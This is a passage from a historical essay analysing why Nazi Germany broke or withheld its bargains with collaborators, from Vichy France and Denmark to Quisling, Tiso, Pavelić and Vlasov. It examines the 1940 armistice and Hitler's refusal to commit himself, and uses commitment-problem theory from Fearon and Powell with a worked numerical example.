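# Why Nazi Germany broke its bargains with collaborators

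## Who collaborated with Nazi Germany, what they asked for and what they got

Between 1938 and 1942 Nazi Germany took control of most of continental Europe. In almost every occupied or dependent country, some politicians, officials and party leaders chose to serve German aims, whether from conviction or calculation. Historians call them collaborators, and use the same word for parties and governments that did so. Collaborators supplied food, workers, soldiers, police and clerks, and many helped to arrest, deport and kill Jews. In return they hoped for a political reward, usually a bearable peace treaty, power for their own party or an independent state. Most had received very little of what they wanted when Germany lost the war.

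Some collaborators could cite a German promise, while others had only a hope. Germany can be accused of breach only where it failed to deliver something it had promised.

### The course of the war

Four moments changed what German friendship seemed to be worth.

In June 1940 collaborating with Germany seemed worth a great deal. German troops had invaded Denmark and Norway in April and attacked in the west on 10 May. The Netherlands surrendered on 15 May and Belgium on 28 May, and France signed an armistice on 22 June (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum). Britain fought on, but the new French leaders did not expect that to last. They chose collaboration because they believed Germany would win and then dominate Europe (Varley, 2023, *No double game but a double bind for Vichy*). That summer German planners and industrialists discussed a "New Order", the Nazi name for a Europe reorganized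 under German rule.

On 22 June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union, sending its armies into lands where nationalists had waited twenty years for a chance at statehood. The invasion also led German officials to ask their partners elsewhere for more weapons, food, workers and fighting men, according to the European history encyclopedia EHNE.

The winter of 1942 to 1943 ended the assumption that Germany would win. Allied troops landed in French North Africa on 8 November 1942, German troops moved into the unoccupied south of France three days later, and a German army surrendered at Stalingrad in early February. Not every collaborator concluded that Germany would lose. According to Durand's *Collaborations politiques franco-allemandes pendant la deuxième guerre mondiale*, the French government now persuaded itself that the war would end in a compromise between the Americans and a weakened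 Germany that still held the continent.

In summer 1944 the Allies landed in Normandy and the Red Army destroyed the German front in Belarus. By mid-September most of France and Belgium was free and Romania had changed sides. Several western collaborators ended the war as exiles in Germany.

### Forms of German control

How much a collaborator could ask for, and which German he had to ask, depended on how Germany ran the country.

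Germany left nobody to bargain with in the territories it annexed. These were all of Austria and Luxembourg and parts of Czechoslovakia, Poland, France and Belgium, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Rule in Occupied Europe*. Regional leaders of the Nazi Party, the Gauleiter, usually governed them. Germany did not formally annex central Poland, which it called the General Government, but the region fared no better. Its governor-general, Hans Frank, reported directly to Hitler and ruled by repression, according to EHNE's *Occupation regimes and logic*.

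Norway and the Netherlands each had a Reichskommissar, a German civilian governor who answered directly to Hitler. Josef Terboven in Norway and Arthur Seyss-Inquart in the Netherlands both kept the national civil service working under them. In the East, Reichskommissar Hinrich Lohse governed the Baltic states and part of Belarus, and Reichskommissar Erich Koch governed Ukraine. Lohse and Koch also formally answered to the Nazi ideologue Alfred Rosenberg, a minister. The historian Richard Evans, reviewing Mark Mazower's *Hitler's Empire* in the London Review of Books in 2008, calls Rosenberg's ministry "largely powerless". Despite the shared title, Nazi leaders had very different plans for the two regions. They classed the Dutch and Norwegians as Germanic and meant to bring them into a Greater Germanic Reich, an enlarged German state, but they wanted the East for settlement, food and raw materials.

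The army kept Belgium, most of northern France and Serbia under military administration. General Alexander von Falkenhausen governed from Brussels through the surviving Belgian civil service, and his territory included two French departments on the Channel coast. German authority was more divided in Paris. The military commander left repression largely to the German police and security services, while Otto Abetz of the Foreign Ministry handled politics. A French politician who wanted something could therefore approach several German authorities.

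Dependent states had their own governments, but Germany could usually pressure them into complying. These states included Vichy France, Slovakia, Croatia and Denmark. Denmark was unusual because German troops occupied it, yet until August 1943 Germany officially recognized it as an independent neutral country and dealt with its government through diplomats. Germany's allies (Italy, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Finland) were more independent. Germany needed their armies, which gave them leverage because withholding those armies would hurt Germany. Romania and Bulgaria used this leverage. Both persecuted Jews, and Romanian forces murdered Jews in the borderlands and in occupied Ukraine, but both governments refused to deport the Jews of their core territories, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Collaboration*.

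The categories describe territories better than countries. Durand points out that France went through all the forms of domination that Germany imposed elsewhere. Germany effectively annexed Alsace and Moselle, ran the Channel departments from Brussels, occupied the rest of the north and left the south to a French government.

### Governments that wanted to save a state

In 1968 the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann drew the usual distinction between state collaboration, in which a government works with the occupier to maintain order and keep the economy running, and collaborationism, in which individuals serve the occupier out of conviction. EHNE, which reports the distinction, adds that the two overlapped and that many of the most extreme collaborationists considered themselves patriots. Hoffmann was thinking of France, and his distinction fits the occupied Soviet lands poorly because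 nationalists there had no state to save.

France is the main example of state collaboration. The armistice left it an unoccupied south, its colonial empire and its navy, as the Armistice Museum's *The 1940 Armistice clauses* (2018) sets out. Marshal Philippe Pétain, a hero of the First World War, governed from Vichy. But the armistice delayed other concessions. A newspaper summary from 1940, *Germany To Occupy Largest Part Of France*, reports that French prisoners would stay in German hands until the conclusion of peace. There were about one and a half million of them. In the armistice text that WW2DB reproduces, the German government states only an "intention" to reduce its occupation of the west coast after hostilities with England ended.

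Pétain's ministers wanted better terms than the armistice gave them. They sought a meeting with Hitler on their own initiative, and Pétain met him at Montoire on 24 October 1940. According to DBNL's *Pétain houdt de boot af*, Hitler asked for French help against Britain and offered France a share of the spoils once Britain was beaten. Six days later Pétain told the French on the radio that he had accepted collaboration in principle. In the text printed on the teaching page *Le régime de Vichy*, he said only that better conditions for the prisoners, lower occupation costs and easier crossing between the zones "could" follow. French officials also justified their policy by two larger aims, protecting French sovereignty and securing a more favourable peace treaty (Varley 2014, *Entangled Enemies*).

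The historian Robert Paxton, who worked from captured German archives, told Dawsey in *Confronting the Histories of Vichy and European Fascism* (2021) that in 1940 the Germans were obsessed with military security and booty and at first cared little how Vichy ran France's internal affairs. The two sides agreed on terms for cooperation in the Paris Protocols of May 1941, but France's reward was modest. Germany was to use airfields in Syria and ports in Tunisia and Senegal. In return, France was to get back 6,800 skilled workers from the prison camps, and its occupation costs were to fall from 20 to 15 million Reichsmarks a day, according to Defense Media Network's *The Failure of Collaboration*.

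Denmark asked for less and kept more. The Nuremberg trial record on the website PHDN shows that on the morning of the invasion, 9 April 1940, a German diplomat told the Danish government that Germany would guarantee the country's integrity and independence and would not interfere in its internal government. Germany had signed a non-aggression pact with Denmark only the year before. The Danes gave in under protest after a few hours. From then on they aimed to preserve as much self-determination as they could, according to the National Museum of Denmark's *German occupation (1940-1945)*.

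Aarhus University's *The occupation, 1940–1945* lists the concessions Denmark made to Germany, one after another. The government approved a volunteer corps for the eastern front, banned the Communist Party and joined Germany's anti-communist pact, and its police detained many more Communists than the Germans had demanded. In exchange, Denmark kept its king, cabinet and parliament, and in the spring of 1943 it held an election free enough for the governing parties to win over 93 percent of the vote and the Danish Nazis about 2 percent. The arrangement collapsed that August, when strikes broke out and the government refused a German demand for curfews, strike bans and the death penalty for sabotage.

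Norway received much the same pledge on the same morning. The *German Ultimatum (Memorandum) to the Norwegian and Danish Governments* (1940), now in Harvard Law School's Nuremberg collection, says Germany has no intention of infringing Norway's integrity and independence "now or in the future" and asks Norway not to resist. The Norwegian king and government refused and fought for two months, so it is debatable whether the pledge was ever part of a bargain.

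### Parties that wanted power

Every occupied country in the west had fascists who expected the German victory to put them in office. Vidkun Quisling led the Norwegian party Nasjonal Samling, which had never won a seat in parliament. On the day of the invasion he proclaimed himself prime minister. The Germans dropped him within a week. He received the title of Minister President only in February 1942, and Terboven still ranked above him. According to EHNE, the appointment nevertheless raised hopes among collaborators in other occupied territories.

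Anton Mussert, an engineer who led the Dutch National Socialist Movement, wanted a self-governing Netherlands within a league of Germanic peoples, preferably including the Dutch-speaking Flemings of Belgium. In Belgium, Staf De Clercq's Flemish National League (VNV) wanted a similar union of all Dutch-speakers. Both plans were hard to reconcile with a Greater Germanic Reich. In Paris, the ex-socialist Marcel Déat and the ex-communist Jacques Doriot led rival parties that received German subsidies, and both called for a full alliance with Germany.

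Hitler generally favoured other collaborators over those who shared his beliefs. Durand argues that the fascist parties had too little to offer. Fewer than one French person in a hundred joined one, and a government of their members would have turned an already hostile public further against the occupier, whereas Pétain's prestige made German demands easier to accept. The Paris parties were useful mainly as a threat to Pétain that he could be replaced by someone more willing. Hitler made the same choice in Romania, where he backed the dictator Ion Antonescu over the fascist Iron Guard, and in Hungary, where for most of the war he preferred the regent Miklós Horthy to the Arrow Cross.

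Smaller movements could lose German favour suddenly. Breton separatists campaigned under German protection after the French defeat, but Germany stopped supporting them in the spring of 1941, when collaboration with Vichy seemed to be making progress.

### Nationalists who wanted a state

Eastern nationalists had a precedent from 1918, when Germany was occupying Poland, the Baltic region, Belarus and Ukraine and posed as a sponsor of national self-determination while planning to rule through puppet governments. Roshwald's *Occupied* contrasts this with the Nazis, who tended to regard the peoples of much of Eastern Europe as racially unworthy of even such token self-rule. People in Kaunas or Lviv in June 1941 had no good way of knowing how much German policy had changed.

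Lithuanian rebels against Soviet rule proclaimed a provisional government on 23 June 1941. The Germans never recognized it and shut it down after six weeks. Stepan Bandera's wing of the Organization of Ukrainian Nationalists proclaimed a Ukrainian state in Lviv on 30 June, and German police arrested its leaders within about two weeks. Rosenberg had urged Hitler to create independent states in the East, but Hitler rejected the idea.

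Andrei Vlasov, a Soviet general whom the Germans captured in July 1942, offered to raise a Russian army against Stalin. For two years German officers used his name on propaganda leaflets but gave him almost no troops. He got a political committee and the beginnings of an army in the autumn of 1944, after Germany had lost nearly all the Soviet territory it had occupied.

Germany still used the people whose political demands it had refused. According to the Holocaust Memorial Museum, the Germans recruited auxiliaries in the Soviet lands throughout the occupation for police forces, military units and civil administration, and the police auxiliaries took part in the massacre of hundreds of thousands of Jews.

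Two nationalist movements did get a state. In March 1939 Hitler summoned the Slovak leader Jozef Tiso, a Catholic priest, and told him to declare independence from Czechoslovakia or face the consequences alone, which in practice meant facing Hungary. The Slovak parliament declared independence the next day, and a treaty of protection followed. In April 1941, as Yugoslavia collapsed, the Croatian fascist movement, the Ustaša, proclaimed an Independent State of Croatia under Ante Pavelić. Roshwald's map of Europe in July 1942 marks it as "nominally independent" but in fact divided between German and Italian troops. Both governments had real power over the people they ruled and used it murderously. Slovak officials deported most of the country's Jews in 1942. The Croatian authorities had killed about 25,000 Jews by the end of that year, and by the Museum's count Croatian police and Ustaša militia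 killed between 320,000 and 340,000 Serbs.

### The record, case by case

| Case | What Germans offered | What the collaborators wanted | What they got | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vichy France (Pétain) | A share of the spoils after Britain's defeat; limited relief in 1941 | Peace treaty, prisoners home, lower costs, sovereignty over all France | Some prisoners and partial relief; no peace treaty; occupation of the south from November 1942 | August 1944 |
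| Denmark | Integrity, independence, no interference in government | As much self-government as possible | King, cabinet, parliament and an election, for over three years | August 1943 |
| Norway (Quisling) | Office, under a Reichskommissar | A peace treaty and a sovereign Norway under his party | The only legal party from 1940; the title of Minister President from 1942 | May 1945 |
| Netherlands (Mussert) | No firm offer on the country's future | A self-governing Dutch state, with Flanders if possible | The only legal party from 1941; the title "Leader of the Dutch People" from 1942; no government | May 1945 |
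| Flanders (VNV) | Posts, with the future of Belgium left open | Union with the Dutch, or Flemish self-rule | Mayoralties and administrative posts; German annexation on paper in December 1944 | September 1944 |
| Slovakia (Tiso) | Protection for a separate state | Self-rule, then independence and safe borders | A state with its own government and army, under German tutelage | German occupation from August 1944; collapse in April 1945 |
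| Croatia (Pavelić) | Recognition of a separate state | An independent Croatia with Bosnia and Dalmatia | A state that included Bosnia; much of the Dalmatian coast went to Italy | May 1945 |
| Lithuania (provisional government) | No recognition | A restored independent state | Six weeks of toleration, then German civil rule | August 1941 |
| Ukraine (Bandera's followers) | Military training before the invasion; no state | An independent Ukraine | Arrest of the leaders; German civil rule | July 1941 |
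| Russia (Vlasov) | Leaflets about a free Russia; in 1944, a committee and an army | A Russian state without the Bolsheviks; command of his own troops | A committee from November 1944 and two divisions, the second incomplete | May 1945 |

Germany offered collaborators less than the talk of broken promises suggests. Denmark and Slovakia had formal undertakings, and France had the armistice and a written agreement from 1941. Mussert and the Ukrainians had nothing comparable. The two movements that got states, in Slovakia and Croatia, got them while Germany was dismantling Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, so granting them statehood served a German purpose at the time.

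Historians give four explanations for this record. The first is that Hitler would not bind himself before final victory, so he put off requests without refusing them. The second is that Nazi racial plans to Germanize some peoples, by absorption, settlement, expulsion or killing, and to subordinate others were incompatible with what the collaborators wanted. The third is polycracy, Hitler's habit of ruling through competing agencies with overlapping powers, which let one German office undo what another had agreed to. The fourth is that the war economy came first, and German demands for labour, food and money overrode any political concessions that anyone in Berlin was prepared to make.

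## What counts as a bargain, what counts as breaking it, and what makes a promise credible

All four explanations assume that Germany made bargains with its collaborators and then broke them. A bargain is an exchange, written or merely understood, of service now for a reward now or later. A breach requires that someone with the power to bind Germany promised to do a particular thing, that the time to do it came, and that Germany did not do it.

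### Five things that people call a broken promise

An explicit promise broken, like Germany's non-aggression pact with Denmark, is the simple case. Anyone with the text and a calendar can check it.

Breach of a deferred promise is harder to prove because the promise falls due later, here usually at the end of the war. Nobody can accuse the promiser of breaking it before then, or at any time if the promiser also decides when the date has arrived. Hitler made Quisling a promise of this kind in April 1943.

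Some promises come from people who cannot deliver them. The German officers who put Vlasov's name on leaflets about a free Russia had no say in what would become of Russia. A French case is less clear. In November 1942 a German diplomat named Schleier confirmed in writing to the French police chief, René Bousquet, that Hitler had no interest in refugees from Alsace and Lorraine and that the French need not worry about them. The next year German police raided Strasbourg's university, which had moved to the southern zone, and deported professors and students. Léon Strauss recounts the letter and the raid in his introduction to Kettenacker (2006), *L'attitude du gouvernement de Vichy face à l'annexion de fait de l'Alsace-Lorraine*. Schleier's letter may not count as a broken promise, because a diplomat may have had no power to bind the police. The SS had taken over German policing in France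 earlier in 1942, as Böhme (1966), a former chief of staff of the German armistice commission, notes in *Deutschland und Frankreich im Zweiten Weltkrieg 1940 — 1944*.

A promiser can also keep the form of a promise but remove its substance. When German and Italian troops entered the southern zone in November 1942, the Vichy government announced that this should not affect its sovereignty and that the police and civil service would remain under its sole authority, according to *Occupation of France*, a wire report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The ministers kept their titles and offices. Vichy's position in the north had been similar for two years. French authority extended there in theory, but Germans controlled justice, policing, finance, the economy and culture, according to City of Paris' *Vichy in Paris*.

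German leaders also encouraged hopes that they never endorsed. Kettenacker argues that after the French defeat Hitler tried to give the impression that France's final treatment would depend on how much it helped him in the war. He did not say what help would earn what reward. Pierre Laval, who returned as head of the Vichy government in April 1942, tried to turn this impression into a deal. In May he wrote to the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, offering French workers to replace Germans fighting in the East and asking for a constructive policy towards France in return. Ribbentrop replied coolly that French assurances were of no use to Germany and that France should prove its goodwill by deeds. Böhme reports that a series of new demands followed, including a doubling of food deliveries. Laval got nothing for his offer, but Germany had not broken a promise to him.

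### Was the armistice a bargain?

The Franco-German armistice of 22 June 1940 is a good test because it is a signed text and French officials accused Germany of two major violations of it, first by absorbing Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1940 and then by occupying the south in November 1942.

The armistice was a bargain, though France signed it under extreme duress, because each side handed over something the other wanted. One could object that a defeated country does not bargain, and the document collection GHDI calls the armistice in fact a diktat, but France had an alternative. The prime minister, Paul Reynaud, wanted the army to capitulate while the government left for the colonies and fought on beside Britain, as Böhme recounts in an earlier instalment of the same history. Pétain refused. By signing, France gave up that option and took its navy and empire out of the war. In exchange,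 it kept both, along with a government and an unoccupied zone.

Most of the twenty-four articles in WW2DB's *Franco-German Armistice* (1940) bind France. Germany's own undertakings are few:

- German troops would occupy the territory north and west of a line on an attached map (Article II).
- In the occupied area Germany would exercise "all rights of an occupying power" (Article III).
- The French government could move to Paris if it wished, and Germany would give it whatever help it needed to run the unoccupied zone from there (also Article III).
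- Germany "solemnly" declared that it did not intend to use the French fleet for its own war, apart from coastal patrol and minesweeping, or to claim the fleet at the peace (Article VIII).
- The agreement would run until a peace treaty, but Germany could end it at once if France failed to meet its obligations (Article XXIV). France had no matching right.

Some of the bitterest French grievances were over actions that did not breach the armistice. Germany could hold the prisoners for years because no peace was concluded, and Hitler could even boast in 1942 that he had agreed to release more than 700,000. Nor did Germany have to act on its stated intention about the west coast while it held France.

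Germany did break its written promise in the armistice to help the French government move to Paris. The breach was small, but it is about as clear as any breach of the armistice. Pétain repeatedly asked to move to Versailles, just outside the capital. In *Chancellor Adolf Hitler's Letter to Marshal Petain Announcing Decision to Occupy Toulon* (1942), Hitler reminded him that he had always refused because the world would conclude that the French government was in German hands. The promise concerned Paris rather than Versailles, but Hitler's reason for refusing applied even more strongly to Paris.

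### Alsace and Lorraine

The armistice contains no clause about Alsace or the Moselle, the part of Lorraine that Germany had held from 1871 to 1918. In July 1940 Germany restored the 1871 frontier and put the region under two Gauleiter with full powers, according to Mémorial Alsace-Moselle's *1940*. German authorities moved the customs border, imposed German currency rules and, from August 1942, conscripted the inhabitants into the German army.

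On 3 September 1940 the French delegation to the armistice commission at Wiesbaden handed over a formal protest. It argued that Germany had signed the convention with the whole of France, within its 1939 frontiers. Kettenacker found that Hitler himself decided against a written reply. French delegates went on to deliver 112 protest notes about the region by July 1944, and none received a written answer.

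German officials came close to conceding the French case in their own records. Otto Abetz, the ambassador in Paris, cabled Berlin that the planned citizenship rules, like a series of earlier decrees, did not conform to the armistice. When the administration in Alsace wanted the armistice commission to complain about French behaviour, the Foreign Office's representative in Wiesbaden refused, because a complaint would lead the French to raise the legal position, "which we wish to avoid".

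One reply German officials used in conversation was that France had treated Alsace-Lorraine as its own in 1918 and 1919, before any peace treaty. Wilhelm Stuckart, a state secretary in the Interior Ministry, collected copies of the French decrees to prove it. The comparison is weak because the 1918 armistice expressly required German troops to leave Alsace-Lorraine, while the 1940 armistice placed no such requirement on France.

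The other reply was that France had secretly agreed. Hitler told the Gauleiter of Alsace, Robert Wagner, that a secret accord guaranteed the region's return. In testimony reproduced by the Mazal Library, a Nuremberg witness said he had also heard of a secret amendment but did not know whether the story was true. Abetz's reports are evidence against such an accord. He wrote that members of the French government had privately called their protests a formality and accepted that Germany would keep the region, but that they could not consent to a cession the armistice had not demanded. They could hardly have argued that way if a secret clause had existed. A few ministers' private acceptance of the loss, reported by an ambassador eager to show that collaboration was working, did not cancel the signed armistice.

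This was a breach, because the armistice gave Germany the rights of an occupier in French territory, and those do not include moving frontiers or drafting the population. But Germany did not break an explicit promise to leave Alsace French, because the armistice contained none. Hitler had repeatedly renounced the region between 1933 and 1939, and a London correspondent in Papers Past's *Annexation of Lorraine* counted those pledges among the promises he had broken. However, he made them in peacetime to an independent France, and they were not part of any bargain with Vichy.

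Germany also never annexed the region in law. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Case of the Alleged Alsatian Deserters* records that British officials searched for a German annexation statute and found none, and that a German yearbook stated in its 1942 and 1943 editions that formal incorporation would follow a victorious end to the war. French ministers drew hope from the lack of a formal annexation. In July 1940 Hitler had publicly announced the return of two Belgian districts, Eupen and Malmedy, but had left Alsace out. Laval was later still suggesting a plebiscite or a buffer state to German diplomats. Germany had already committed a breach by taking the land, but by not issuing a decree it let the French go on imagining that they might get it back.

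### November 1942

Hitler responded to the Allied landings in North Africa by sending his army across the demarcation line. *Petain's Protest*, in Papers Past, reports that Pétain protested to Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt that this broke the armistice.

Whether Germany broke the armistice depends on Article XXIV, which let Germany terminate the agreement if France defaulted. Hitler did not invoke that right in *Chancellor Adolf Hitler's Letter to Marshal Petain Announcing Complete German Occupation* (1942). He wrote that the foundations of the armistice had "ceased to exist" because France could no longer defend itself against the Allies. He also complained about one French general, Henri Giraud, who had escaped from captivity and joined the Allies, and said that Germany would not tolerate the end of the armistice.

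Hitler breached the armistice when he stopped observing the demarcation line on 11 November, although the argument from changed circumstances has some basis. The armistice had left the Mediterranean coast in French hands, and a disarmed France could not hold it against an invasion. But Hitler had thin grounds for claiming that France had defaulted, because French troops had just resisted the landings, with heavy losses in Morocco and at Oran, although there was little fighting at Algiers. A party that says circumstances have dissolved an agreement must also release the other side from it, and Hitler still wanted France to keep paying, leave its prisoners in Germany and run the country for him.

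His letter also made new promises, including that German troops would go back behind the line as soon as the Mediterranean was safe. This deferred promise let Germany decide when to withdraw, and the troops never went back. The Germans also announced that they would stay out of the naval base at Toulon because French naval commanders had given a pledge, according to Papers Past's *All Vichy France*. German troops entered the base on 27 November.

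Whether Germany broke its bargain is less clear at Toulon than in the crossing of the line. In Hitler's account, the French admiral there promised on 11 November to fight any attacker, but an order went out the next day not to fire on an Allied landing. If so, the French broke the arrangement first, but the evidence is Hitler's own letter, and he wanted the ships. French crews scuttled most of the fleet as the Germans arrived, so Germany never had much chance to break its declaration about using it. *When Petain Bowed to Hitler*, in Papers Past, quotes Pétain's answer, "I can only bow to these decisions."

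### Why a promise may not be believable

The British government had decided long before not to rely on the fleet clause. Its ambassador to France telegraphed the terms to London in June 1940, according to *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador's report to Washington. On 3 July British warships attacked the French squadron at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria and killed about 1,300 men. The British had reason to attack even if Hitler meant his promise in June, because once the ships lay in ports under German control, he could change his mind and nobody could punish him for it.

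Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The standard account is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon argues that because war harms both sides, there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and he asks why they sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that a state may have "an incentive to renege on the terms", and no higher authority exists to hold it to them. The other side foresees this and refuses the deal.

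In Fearon's version, a bargain can fail because the two sides' positions will change, even if they understand each other perfectly and neither has bad character or hidden motives. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to demand as little later as it does now, so its rival may prefer to fight today. Concessions can have the same effect when they strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some small islands, and the Finns refused partly because they could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more.

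Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows how a shift in power limits what the rising party can credibly promise. In his model, two parties divide a benefit worth 1 each year. Suppose each values next year's benefit at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. Today the rising party could secure 6.5 by fighting and its rival 3, with 0.5 lost to destruction. Many bargains would leave both better off, such as 6.75 and 3.25. But suppose that next year the rising party will be able to secure 9 by force. From then on it will never settle for less than 9, so its rival can count on at most 1. Even if the rising party gives up the entire benefit this year, the most it can credibly offer is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 9) = 1.9. The rival can get 3 by fighting now, so it fights. Powell shows that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, underlies all the commitment problems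 Fearon describes.

The armistice produced a shift of this kind. France surrendered weapons and fortifications, demobilized its army and laid up its fleet, and each step made it easier for Germany to ignore French wishes later. Pétain's ministers signed anyway because they expected Britain to lose and so saw almost no value in fighting on.

### A worked example

Fearon and Powell explain why wars start, but most collaborators in occupied Europe could not threaten war. They could withhold willing service, and a simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows how far that protects a promise.

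Suppose a strong party is due to keep a promise, which would mean giving up something worth 10. The weaker party's willing service is worth 4 a year to the strong party. Willing service will continue for as long as it is needed if the strong party keeps its word, but will stop for good if it doesn't. Each year there is a 0.8 chance that the strong party will still need the service the next year.

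Next year's service is then worth 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, the following year's 4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.56, and so on. These add up to 4 × 0.8/0.2 = 16. Breaking the promise saves the strong party 10 but loses it future service worth 16, so it keeps the promise even if it is wholly selfish.

If the chance falls to 0.5, the future service is worth 4 × 0.5/0.5 = 4, and the strong party breaks the promise. It also breaks the promise if the chance stays at 0.8 but force alone could extract 3 of the 4. Then only 1 a year depends on goodwill, so the future value at stake is 1 × 0.8/0.2 = 4.

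| Chance that the need lasts another year | Willing service per year | Obtainable by force | Future value at stake | Cost of the promise | The strong party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 10 | keeps it |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 | breaks it |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 10 | breaks it |

In general, the strong party keeps a promise when what it gives up by doing so, *C*, is less than (*s* − *f*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). Here *s* is the yearly value of willing service, *f* is the part of that value that force could obtain, and *p* is the chance that the need continues. If force could obtain nothing, the promise in the example holds as long as *p* is above about 0.71. If force could obtain 3 of the 4, *p* has to exceed 0.91.

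Force matters so much because it reduces, in every future year, what Germany gains from keeping a bargain. Force had limits in France, where Böhme judged that German officials neither could nor wanted to run so complicated a country without a French government. This is why Laval's haggling from the summer of 1942 had some success. In Denmark, too, a cooperative government spared Germany from having to govern the country itself.

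A promise to reward collaborators after victory is hard to believe. If Germany no longer needs their service once it has won, *p* is zero when the reward is due. Germany then loses no future value by breaking the promise, so any sacrifice needed to keep it is too great. The promise is credible only if Germany will still want help after the war, for example with governing.

### What the sum leaves out

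The example assumes that the weaker party stops serving when the strong one breaks its word, but Vichy kept serving. Its delegates protested about Alsace on 3 September 1940, and seven weeks later Pétain shook Hitler's hand at Montoire. If the weaker party keeps serving after a breach, the strong party loses nothing by breaking its word, whatever the value of *p*.

Conviction was part of the reason. Laval thought Bolshevism would spread across Europe unless Germany won, and he said on the radio in June 1942 that he wished for a German victory. After that, he could not easily threaten to stop helping the Germans. Honour was another part. When President Roosevelt explained the landings in North Africa, Pétain answered in *Marshal Henri Petain's Reply to President Roosevelt's Note of November 8, 1942* that France would defend its empire against anyone and that he would keep his word. French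 sailors and soldiers died carrying out that promise three days before Hitler sent troops across the demarcation line.

French officials got further when they did hold something back. German currency rules cut off payments from Alsace to the rest of France in October 1940, and in December the French finance minister froze Alsatian and Lorrainer money in French banks. The German side had more to collect than to pay. It wanted to include the region in the general Franco-German payments agreement, which would have implied that Alsace was German. The French negotiator, Maurice Couve de Murville, refused through seven months of suspended talks. France did not get Alsace back, but it avoided signing the region away. In autumn 1941 the Germans accepted a separate arrangement and a French letter restating the protest of September 1940, as Kettenacker relates.

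The sum also leaves out third parties. If the strong party would also lose 7 in cooperation from others who were watching, its total loss from breaking the promise at a chance of 0.5 rises from 4 to 11, and it keeps its word. Hitler's refusal to let Pétain near Paris shows that he did care how his treatment of France looked abroad, although in that case the concern led him to break a promise. But third parties can only punish a broken promise if they hear about it, and Vichy spared Germany much of the embarrassment by keeping all 112 protest notes out of the press of the unoccupied zone. Its ministers feared that publicity would provoke Hitler into proclaiming the annexation, and in 1940 they still hoped for a good relationship with the winner.

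The sum uses a fixed 10 for the German side, but that number depends on what the strong party wants. Powell similarly argues that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had grown surer of Hitler's demands and was unwilling to meet them, not because it was unsure what they were. If a promised reward runs against a leader's central aims, the leader may lose 100 or 1,000 by granting it, and no plausible amount of service will secure it.

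Finally, the calculation treats the strong party as a single actor. Fearon explicitly makes the same simplification about states. Powell relaxes it and shows that a faction may choose a war that is bad for its country if winning would help it stay in office. In the payments dispute, the Gauleiter of Alsace and Lorraine wanted no special arrangement, but ministries in Berlin overruled them. Often one German office benefited from a collaborator's service while a different office would have had to give something up in return, so the first could promise freely.

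## Hitler's refusal to commit himself before final victory

The simplest explanation for the missing rewards is that Hitler would not say what they were going to be. French, Spanish, Arab and Norwegian leaders all asked him to settle the future of territory they cared about, and he usually told them to wait for the end of the war or for some victory on the way to it. The argument from deferral has three premises:

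1. Hitler had not decided the final shape of Europe, or had decided it and wanted to keep it secret.
2. Any declaration would limit his choices later or offend another partner whose help he needed.
3. Where Germany had power, it could get what it wanted without declaring anything.

If all three are true, Hitler had little to gain from making a definite promise before victory and good reason to let every partner keep hoping.

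Hitler may have refused to commit himself because he was undecided, or because he had decided and was hiding it. Collaborators heard "not yet" either way, but serving Germany well could improve their countries' terms only if he was still undecided.

### The conference of 16 July 1941

The best evidence for the argument comes from a conference of about five hours at Hitler's headquarters, three and a half weeks after the invasion of the Soviet Union. Hitler met Hermann Göring, Alfred Rosenberg, Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the minister Hans Lammers and Martin Bormann, who ran the Nazi Party's central office. Bormann's notes survive as *Martin Bormann’s Minutes of a Meeting at Hitler’s Headquarters*. They are a summary rather than a transcript, and Bormann favoured harsh rule in the East, so he may have sharpened some phrases. But Hitler had no obvious reason to mislead these men about his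 aims, since they would carry out his plans.

Hitler began by complaining that a Vichy newspaper had called the war against the Soviet Union Europe's war. He took this as a hint that other European states ought to share in the gains. He told the meeting that the Germans themselves had to know what they wanted but should not proclaim it. Declarations were unnecessary, he said, because "wherever our power extends, we can do everything", and Germany could do nothing beyond that anyway.

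This is the third premise, and it is weaker than it sounds. A declaration is superfluous only if force can obtain everything that a promise could. In the worked example above, Hitler was assuming that *f*, the part of a collaborator's service that force can extract, was as large as *s*, the whole of it. Keitel raised a difficulty the same afternoon when he said that the army could not put a sentry in front of every shed and railway station, so the inhabitants would have to be responsible for their own affairs. His solution was to shoot people who failed in their duties.

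Hitler then said that Germany should proceed as it had in Norway, Denmark, Holland and Belgium, where "we said nothing about our aims". This was not strictly accurate, because on the morning of the invasion German diplomats had told the Danes and Norwegians that Germany did not intend to infringe their independence. Hitler may have forgotten these assurances, or he may not have counted them as statements of his aims. If he didn't count them, the Danish government had relied for fifteen months on assurances he considered irrelevant to what he would eventually do.

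In the East, Germany was to act "as though we wanted to exercise a mandate only", but it would never withdraw. German officials were to present themselves as liberators and talk about order, food and traffic while secretly preparing the permanent arrangement. Hitler explained he did not want to make enemies of any people "prematurely and unnecessarily".

Hitler had already decided the future of several territories. The Crimea's entire population was to be removed and replaced with German settlers. The Baltic region, formerly Austrian Galicia and the Volga German colony were to become Reich territory, and the oil district around Baku a German military colony. As part of his racial policy, he also wanted only Germans to carry arms in the East. Hitler had therefore already ruled out what Lithuanian and Ukrainian nationalists wanted while they were still waiting for an answer that July.

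Two of his remarks concerned allies whose armies were then fighting beside Germany. He wanted officials to prepare "with great caution" for the annexation of Finland as a federated state. He said that relations with Romania were good but might not stay good, and that Germany should draw its frontiers accordingly, because "One ought not to depend on the good will of other people". Hitler understood the commitment problem from his own side and did not intend to be in a position where he had to trust his allies.

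The minutes are much less informative about western Europe. The sentence about Norway, Denmark, Holland and Belgium implies that Hitler had unannounced aims there, but Bormann did not record them.

### Rival claims to French Africa

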